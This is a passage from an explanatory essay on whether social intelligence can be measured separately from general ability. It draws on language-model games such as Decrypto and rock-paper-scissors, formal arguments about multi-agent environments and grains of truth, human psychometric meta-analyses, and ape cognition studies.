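Lupu and colleagues also adapted two experiments from child psychology. In the first, they asked the model playing Eve to guess the keywords. In a separate prompt, they revealed the keywords and asked what it had previously thought they were, and in another they asked what a second eavesdropper would have thought. Most models did well on a lenient standard, which they pass if they don't name the real keywords. No model passed more than 10% of the time on a strict standard that requires it to repeat its own earlier guess exactly.

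However, the strict standard measures whether the model can reproduce its earlier guess without seeing it, because the three prompts were independent. A person could remember the guess. A second eavesdropper could also reasonably have guessed different words.

In the other experiment, the model playing Alice had to predict Eve's guess. Every model except Llama 3.1-70B predicted that Eve would get the code right on nearly every turn, but she did so about 52% of the time. Some predicted this even on the first turn, when Eve can only guess at random among 24 codes. Reminding the models that Eve didn't know the keywords did not help.

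This is good evidence of a failure to take Eve's perspective, since the correct answer on the first turn takes almost no skill with words. But prediction accuracy is a misleading measure, because a model that always names the real code, regardless of what Eve knows, will be right about 52% of the time. Llama 3.1-70B was the only model whose answers reflected that Eve had to guess, yet it was less accurate than the others.

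The strongest models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, are now much weaker than the best current models. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* repeats the finding that reasoning models did worse than older ones on these tasks, but gives no scores for newer models.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Most tests of theory of mind consist of questions about a short story, such as where Sally will look for her marble. Models may be able to answer these questions without social ability. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that models can reach up to 99% accuracy on some tasks by exploiting accidental patterns. For example, if the right answer in a set of stories is always the first place mentioned, a model can learn that rule without considering what Sally believes. Questions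 about beliefs were especially prone to such shortcuts, because a model can often answer them by tracking where things are.

Training a model on such questions may not help it in a game either. Lupu and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1-8B that other researchers had trained on theory-of-mind data. It did no better in Decrypto than the ordinary version, and if anything slightly worse.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Position*. They distinguish *literal* theory of mind, predicting what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, adapting to what others do. We expect a person who knows that an opponent will play rock to play paper, but a language model may predict rock and still not play paper.

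They tested this with 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. They measured adaptation by *regret*, the best possible player's reward minus the model's. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, so random play has an average regret of 1 per round. They also calculated what the regret would have been if the model had acted on its own predictions. They compared the model with a simple learning program that keeps a table of results.

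| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it followed its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-based program | 97% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 70B predicted its opponent almost perfectly but played about as badly as a random player. The distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, played almost perfectly but predicted poorly, so neither skill guarantees the other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the mismatch between what models predict and what they do the "knowing-doing gap".

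This gap isn't necessarily social. In a further experiment, Llama 3 70B was told which move its opponent was about to make, so it had nothing left to predict. Its regret was still 0.24, three times that of the table-based program. When it was explicitly asked to maximise its reward but given no record of past rounds, its regret rose to 1.28, which is worse than random play. The model struggled to use the pay-offs to choose a move, a weakness that a single-player puzzle could also reveal.

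The opponents in these tests may not require social ability either. Predicting a rock-paper-scissors player that always shows rock takes no more social ability than predicting a lamp that always stays on. The tests also include the prisoner's dilemma, but if the partner's moves don't depend on the model's, the model can play perfectly by always defecting, without predicting anything. A model with high regret (a score far below the best possible) may just prefer to cooperate.

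Partners that react to the model's moves are a better test. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 also played against partners that used strategies like *tit-for-tat*, which copies the other player's last move. Its regret rose from 0.07 to 0.91 in rock-paper-scissors and from 0.12 to 4.79 in the prisoner's dilemma. In a third game, where the players gain by coordinating, it did better than the table-based program even with a reactive partner. How well it adapted therefore depended heavily on the game.

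There is still a good case for testing models with questions. Riemer and colleagues acknowledge that prediction is enough when a person makes the decision and only wants advice about what others will do. But they argue that people usually also want a recommendation, and that good predictions are a poor reason to let a model act by itself.

Their own results provide a stronger defence of questions as a measure of social ability alone. A question about the partner leaves out the pay-offs, so a wrong answer is more likely to reflect a poor understanding of the partner. A bad result in a game could come from misunderstanding the partner or from mishandling the pay-offs. Questions are the more specific test, provided they can't be answered by shortcuts, while games cover more of what social intelligence is for. A tester who uses both with the same partner can see whether a model fails to predict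 what the partner will do or fails to act on that prediction.

### Evidence for each confound

The table lists the evidence that each confound affects each design. A dash means these studies provide no direct evidence, so the confound may still be present.

| Design | Memory | Language | Rule comprehension | Familiarity from training data | Judge bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played conversations | Goel and Zhu's summaries improved scores | Vague wording lowered goal completion in all four models | – | Training on SOTOPIA raised one model's goal score from 6.71 to 8.42 | GPT-4 overrated believability in long series |
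| Scripted stories | – | – | – | – | None, as the answers are fixed |
| Votes on single replies | – | – | – | – | AI judges matched experts less than half the time, so people vote instead |
| Decrypto | Small, as players can see all past hints | GloVe intercepted nearly as many codes as GPT-4o | Small for two Llama models, as rewording the rules changed little | – | None, as the rules decide who wins |
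| Theory-of-mind questions | – | – | – | Shortcuts allowed up to 99% accuracy | – |
| Repeated games | Removing the record of past rounds changed Llama 3's results | – | Llama 3 chose badly even when it knew its opponent's next move | – | None, as the pay-offs decide the score |

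## Can social ability be separated from general ability at all?

Better controls could remove many of the confounds in tests of language models. But there is a mathematical argument that no environment can require social ability alone. The argument treats the other agents as part of the environment.

### Folding the other agents into the environment

An agent in the 2014 framework is a rule for choosing actions, also called a *policy*. Suppose the evaluated agent plays a two-player game in which both players see everything. Let h be the history of the game, a the evaluated agent's next action and b the other player's. The other player's policy π₂ gives the probability of b, and the game μ gives the probability of each observation o and reward r that can follow. We can combine the two:

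ν(o, r | h, a) = Σ π₂(b | h) × μ(o, r | h, a, b)

The sum runs over all of the other player's possible actions, so b doesn't appear on the left. The result, ν, gives the probability of each observation and reward given the history and a single agent's action, as a single-agent environment does. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) calls ν the agent's *subjective environment* and stresses that it is an ordinary environment. The same step works with more players. If the players can't see everything, the step also averages over whatever the evaluated agent has not seen.

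Suppose the agent being tested wins a round of matching pennies if the coins match, and its opponent shows the opposite of the agent's previous move 80% of the time. If the agent last showed tails, heads now wins with a probability of 0.8, for an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A fruit machine with two levers could offer the same odds if the lever the agent did not pull last time paid out 80% of the time. Every agent would earn the same on average from the machine as from the opponent.

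The opponent can also be a learner, because a learning algorithm is a policy too. If a computer can run the game and the opponents, a single program can simulate them all (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*).

We can do this for every combination of game, slot and line-up in the 2014 formula. Each combination becomes a single-agent environment ν, and its weight W(ν) is the product of the three original weights:

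Υ(π) = Σ W(ν) × V(π, ν)

The 2014 measure of social intelligence has the same form as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, so it measures general intelligence with different weights, and no single environment requires only social ability in an absolute sense. An agent could always get the same score by learning how the environment behaves, as it would with a complicated machine, without any idea that it was dealing with someone.

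Alexander's tests, in which the opponent is a copy of the evaluated agent, are a partial exception. We can still treat the copy as part of the environment, but the environment then differs for each agent, so no single machine can replace the opponent for all of them.

But the argument may prove too much, because it would also imply that no environment requires spatial ability. We can describe a maze as a table that lists which button leads from each numbered state to the next, with no mention of walls or distances, and an agent could solve the maze by learning the table. Most people would conclude that spatial ability still exists, but is a matter of how an agent solves mazes and how quickly.

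### Knowing how agents behave

We can defend social ability in the same way. It may consist of prior knowledge about how agents tend to behave, for example that they have goals, notice what others do and repeat what has worked. An agent with unlimited time and memory could do without this knowledge, but real agents have to learn from a few encounters.

Suppose two learners face an opponent that follows a fixed rule. One treats the opponent as an unknown machine and starts with 1,048,576 equally likely rules. The other knows how players usually behave and starts with only eight. If each round rules out half of the remaining rules, the first learner needs 20 rounds to find the right one and the second needs three, so only the second will find it in a ten-round game.

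Knowledge of goals should give a player an advantage across a whole class of games with other agents, but not against a machine that follows an equally complicated but arbitrary rule. A tester could check for this pattern even though every game in the class is formally a single-agent problem. The games would have to be short, because a long-run average hides slow learning.

Social ability can be defined by its subject matter, much as Thorndike distinguished intelligence about people from intelligence about things and symbols. It could still depend on general ability, since a good general learner that has met many agents will probably have picked up the knowledge that social ability requires. Defining it this way shows that social ability could be a distinct cause of good results, but not that it varies independently of general ability in any real group of agents.

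### Agents that model each other

Other agents may also pose a problem that fruit machines don't, because they can try to model the agent that is modelling them. Game theorists study this using *Bayesian* agents, which assign a probability to each policy another agent might have, update these probabilities as they watch it play, and choose the best action given their beliefs.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such agents converge to an approximate *Nash equilibrium* in a repeated game they know, if each gives some positive probability to the policies the others are actually using. This condition is called a *grain of truth*. In an approximate Nash equilibrium, no agent could gain more than a tiny amount by changing its policy alone.

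It is hard to guarantee that each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning a nonzero probability for the other agent's actual policy. Suppose each agent considers only a certain set of policies that the other might follow. The best policy for an agent with those beliefs may lie outside the set. If this happens to both agents, each has given a probability of zero to what the other is doing, and evidence cannot correct this because updating never raises a probability of zero. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large set of policies that also contains the best responses for an agent that is uncertain which policy in the set the other is following.

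Leike and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their set of policies includes, for each time t, one that cooperates until t or until the other player defects, then defects forever. It also includes a policy that never defects first. An agent that expects an opponent from this set does best to cooperate until it thinks a defection is close enough, then defect forever. That behaviour is also in the set, so two such agents have a grain of truth.

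This no longer holds if we add the copying strategy tit-for-tat. For example, after a round of mutual defection, it may now be worth cooperating again in case the opponent is playing tit-for-tat and will follow. But none of the original policies ever returns to cooperation, and tit-for-tat does so only after the other player has. According to Leike and colleagues, this is typical because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and two agents can't each be more powerful than the other.

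Leike and colleagues' solution uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will probably do, even if the program consults the oracle. A program could try to contradict the oracle by querying which of two outputs it is more likely to produce and then producing the other. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, so that both outputs are equally likely. With such an oracle, they construct a set that contains every policy a computer can run, along with the best responses to uncertainty about which policies in the set other agents follow.

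No computer can run the oracle exactly. A program can produce a series of answers that eventually settles on the right one, but nobody can tell when it has settled.

Even a grain of truth isn't enough if the agents don't know what game they are in. In another of the paper's examples, one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails and wins when the coins match. The other always shows heads and wins when they differ. The first wins 2/3 of the rounds and the second wins 1/3, and either could win every round by changing its policy. But each starts out almost certain that any change will bring a reward of 0 forever, so neither changes.

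Leike and colleagues get around this with *Thompson sampling*. Each agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, choosing more likely ones more often, and acts for a while as if it were true. This makes the agents explore, and the probability that each is playing close to its best response approaches 1. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the three original researchers, found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution for the Bayesian players in Kalai and Lehrer's version, and they supply that proof.

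These results support both sides. They show why ordinary learners struggle with partners that also learn. Such a partner can be as complicated as the learner and changes in response to it. But the solution depends on treating the other agents as part of the environment. Wyeth and colleagues note that in their most general setting, an agent's beliefs need not distinguish an opponent from any other part of the world. So an ideal agent with enough general ability needs no separate social ability. The regress is evidence of a separate ability only if some limited agents handle it better than others with equal general ability.

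Agents can also reach an equilibrium without being good with others. In the prisoner's dilemma example, they may cooperate forever or end up defecting forever. Both are equilibria, but the agents earn much less from mutual defection.

### General ability as a special case of social ability

In 2014, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo also raised the opposite possibility, that general intelligence is a special case of social intelligence in which other agents hardly matter. This works formally because a test made up only of one-slot environments still fits their definition.

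Every social test is also a single-agent test if the other agents are counted as part of the environment, and every single-agent test is a social test with zero other agents. Since each kind of intelligence can contain the other, the formulas don't determine the boundary between them, which depends on which environments get the most weight.

The two researchers wanted to draw the boundary by subtracting the problems for which general intelligence is enough. The folding argument shows that if "enough" means enough for an agent with unlimited general intelligence, no problems will be left. The tester has to ask instead which problems a particular group of agents cannot solve, even though they are good at other things. We can investigate that by testing real agents.

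### Evidence from people

People's scores on almost all mental tests are positively correlated, typically at 0.3 to 0.5. A separate social ability could therefore still be related to other abilities, but tests of it should correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of vocabulary or reasoning, a property called discriminant validity.

Early tests did not meet this standard. In 1937, Saul Stein and Robert Thorndike, Edward's son, concluded that researchers had failed to separate social from verbal intelligence. According to the review *Quantifying social performance*, researchers largely abandoned the subject less than two decades after it began because they doubted that the tests measured what they were supposed to. In the 1960s, the psychologist Lee Cronbach called this line of research "fruitless".

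One reason for the failure may be that the tests used written text, which gave good readers an advantage on both social and verbal tests. A *multitrait-multimethod* study addresses this by measuring each of several abilities in several ways, such as with text, pictures and recordings. If scores on two social tests correlate only when both use text, the tests are probably measuring reading. Susanne Weis and Heinz-Martin Süß revived the search for social intelligence with this design, and related work produced the Magdeburg Test of Social Intelligence.

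*Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?* (Bryan and Mayer, 2021) combined 87 studies with over 24,000 participants, including three samples that took the Magdeburg test. It grouped tests of social, emotional and personal intelligence (understanding personality) as "people-centred", and tests of spatial, numerical and abstract reasoning as "thing-centred". After correction for test unreliability, the people-centred tests correlated at 0.43 with each other and at 0.29 with the thing-centred tests, which correlated at 0.74 with each other.

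That supports a partial separation between the two groups, but the results for social intelligence itself are much weaker. The table shows how the social intelligence tests correlated with one another and with other tests.

| Social intelligence tests compared with | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Other social intelligence tests | 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.38 |
| Emotional intelligence | 0.23 | 0.07 to 0.37 |
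| Vocabulary and verbal knowledge | 0.38 | 0.32 to 0.44 |
| Short-term memory | 0.38 | 0.28 to 0.47 |
| Abstract reasoning | 0.30 | 0.23 to 0.38 |
| Visual and spatial ability | 0.29 | 0.21 to 0.37 |
| Numerical ability | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.33 |

Social intelligence tests correlate no more strongly with each other than with tests of vocabulary or memory. The memory result comes from people who took the Magdeburg test, which is one of the newer tests, so newer tests have not removed the overlap. A single study of 646 people found a correlation of 0.78 between social intelligence and reading and writing, though the interval around that estimate runs from 0.35 to 0.94.

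Bryan and Mayer point out that this differs from the old complaint that social intelligence is just general intelligence under another name. If that complaint were right, these correlations should be high, but most are low. The more basic problem is that the social tests don't seem to all measure the same thing. Their reliability averaged only 0.63, and correcting for this makes the figures in the table larger than the raw correlations. For two tests of average reliability, a corrected correlation of 0.33 corresponds to a raw one of about 0.21.

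The tests may also disagree because researchers mean different things by social intelligence. There is little reason to expect a test of etiquette to give the same results as a test of reading faces. *Social emotional ability development (SEAD)* notes that researchers often use the term interchangeably with social awareness, social competence, social skills and even practical intelligence.

Some of the best evidence for a separate social ability comes from studies, cited by Bryan and Mayer, of how well tests predict performance in college courses. Personal intelligence improved predictions for courses about people, beyond what verbal, numerical and spatial ability predicted, but not for science and mathematics courses. If it had helped only by reducing the noise in the measurement of general ability, as adding any reliable test can, it should have improved predictions for the science and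 mathematics courses too.

All these tests have right and wrong answers, and most participants were university students. Very few psychologists have measured social intelligence as the 2014 definition requires, by putting people among other people and seeing how well they do. The human results are therefore better evidence of how people judge others than of how they deal with them.

### Evidence from apes and children

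Comparisons between species separate social ability from general ability more clearly. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool that works. Six were social, such as copying a solution, understanding a pointing gesture or following someone's gaze.

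On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees were both right about 68% of the time, and orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, children were right about 74% of the time and both ape species between 33% and 36%. If the children had done better on the social tasks only because they were more intelligent in general, they should have outscored the chimpanzees on the physical tasks too.

The size of the gap is hard to interpret, because an animal that guessed would be right a third or half of the time on some tasks and never on others. All the social tasks also involved a human experimenter. The apes had grown up in close contact with people, but they had to interpret the gestures and gaze of another species through a mesh or a plastic window. The children dealt with their own species and had a parent in the room. The social scores measure how well each species deals with humans, and children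 might do badly if a chimpanzee gave the test.

*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* describes a later study that added control conditions missing from some of the original tasks and found that monkeys performed about as well as apes. Either monkeys are more capable than many people assume, or the battery is poor at detecting differences between primates. This uncertainty affects other comparisons too, since researchers have used all or part of the battery with ten other primate species, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*.

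A difference between species also doesn't show that the two abilities are separate within a species. To show that, we need to know whether individuals who do well on one social task also do well on the others. Herrmann, Hernández-Lloreda and colleagues (2010) examined this in *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities of Children and Chimpanzees* by applying factor analysis to the results of 106 chimpanzees and 105 children on 15 tasks. Factor analysis is a way to find a small number of underlying abilities, or factors, that could explain the correlations between many tests.

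Children and chimpanzees both had a factor for spatial tasks. The children also had separate factors for physical and social tasks, while the chimpanzees had a single factor for both. The same test therefore measured a distinct social ability in the children but not in the chimpanzees.

In *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*, Bohn, Völter and colleagues (2026) gave 48 great apes from four species six tasks over a year and a half, and added data from other tasks the same apes had done. Scores on the non-social tasks correlated with each other, but scores on the social tasks didn't correlate with each other or with the non-social scores. This is evidence against both a single general ability and a single social ability in apes.

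Noise may explain part of this. In the 2007 battery, the physical tasks had 78 trials in total and the social tasks had 35, only three of them for social learning. Tests that short tend to correlate weakly. Low scores can also weaken correlations, because scores vary little when nearly every ape fails a task. But Bohn and colleagues found that stable differences between individuals best predicted performance on their tasks, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

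Bohn suggests in the Association for Psychological Science's *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other* that ape cognition may be organised into different categories from the ones we use for humans. Gaze following and copying may be related skills in children but not in apes. A tester who gave each species a single social score would then be averaging largely unrelated abilities in some of them.

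### Evidence from language models

Language models show a much stronger general factor than people do. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores, and every benchmark's *loading* (its correlation with the factor) was above 0.76.

Earlier analyses differ on the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes an analysis of 29 models and 34 tasks that found three factors: predicting text, reasoning and comprehension. Another analysis found a general factor, named "Artificial General Ability", and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6% of the variation.

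None of these analyses reports a distinct social factor, but that is weak evidence against one. A factor can appear only if the tests include several tasks that depend on it. If a researcher gave people ten tests of reading and reasoning, the analysis would not find a musical factor, even if those people differed widely in musical ability. A better analysis would add several social tasks in different formats, so that a shared format, such as dialogue or role-play, could not explain any social factor it found.

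Some results suggest that social ability can be partly separated from general ability. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models before and after *post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training consistently improved answers about stories in which a character's belief is true, which mainly require reading comprehension, but it did not always improve answers about what characters think. Every model in the comparison averaged below 0.6 on false-belief stories.

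False-belief questions are also harder, however, because they require the same reading comprehension as true-belief questions plus an understanding of the character's mind. If a single ability is improving, we should expect models to improve on easy questions before hard ones. Models that got better at false-belief questions but worse at equally difficult questions about physical objects would be stronger evidence of two abilities.

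### Why correlated scores don't prove a single ability

Even if social tasks had high loadings on the general factor, models might still have a separate social ability. Among children aged 5 to 15, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, even though they are different traits. For models, size and amount of training play a similar role to age. A larger model trained on more text is trained on more mathematics and conversation, so it may improve at both even if it handles them in entirely different ways.

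Suppose a model's social and mathematical scores are each the sum of a shared part, which depends only on the scale of training, and a separate part, which is unrelated to anything else. If the shared part has a variance of 9 across models and each separate part has a variance of 1, the correlation between the scores is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. Among models with the same scale of training, the correlation is 0. A factor analysis of all the models would find one strong factor, even though the two abilities are related only because developers increase both when they scale up training.

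Models are less independent of each other than people are. Many are versions of the same base model or learned from another model's output, so they share strengths and weaknesses, and a sample of 156 models may contain much less information than a sample of 156 people. If most developers train for both conversation and mathematics, the sample may not include any model that improved at one without improving at the other.

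Comparing models of similar scale from different developers would help, but an experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could take two copies of a model, give one extra training in games with many kinds of partner and the other an equal amount in single-player puzzles, then test both on new partners and new puzzles. If each copy improved mainly at its own kind of task, the two abilities would be at least partly separate in that model, even if they were closely correlated across existing models. If both copies improved equally at both kinds of task, it would be hard to say what a separate social score was measuring.
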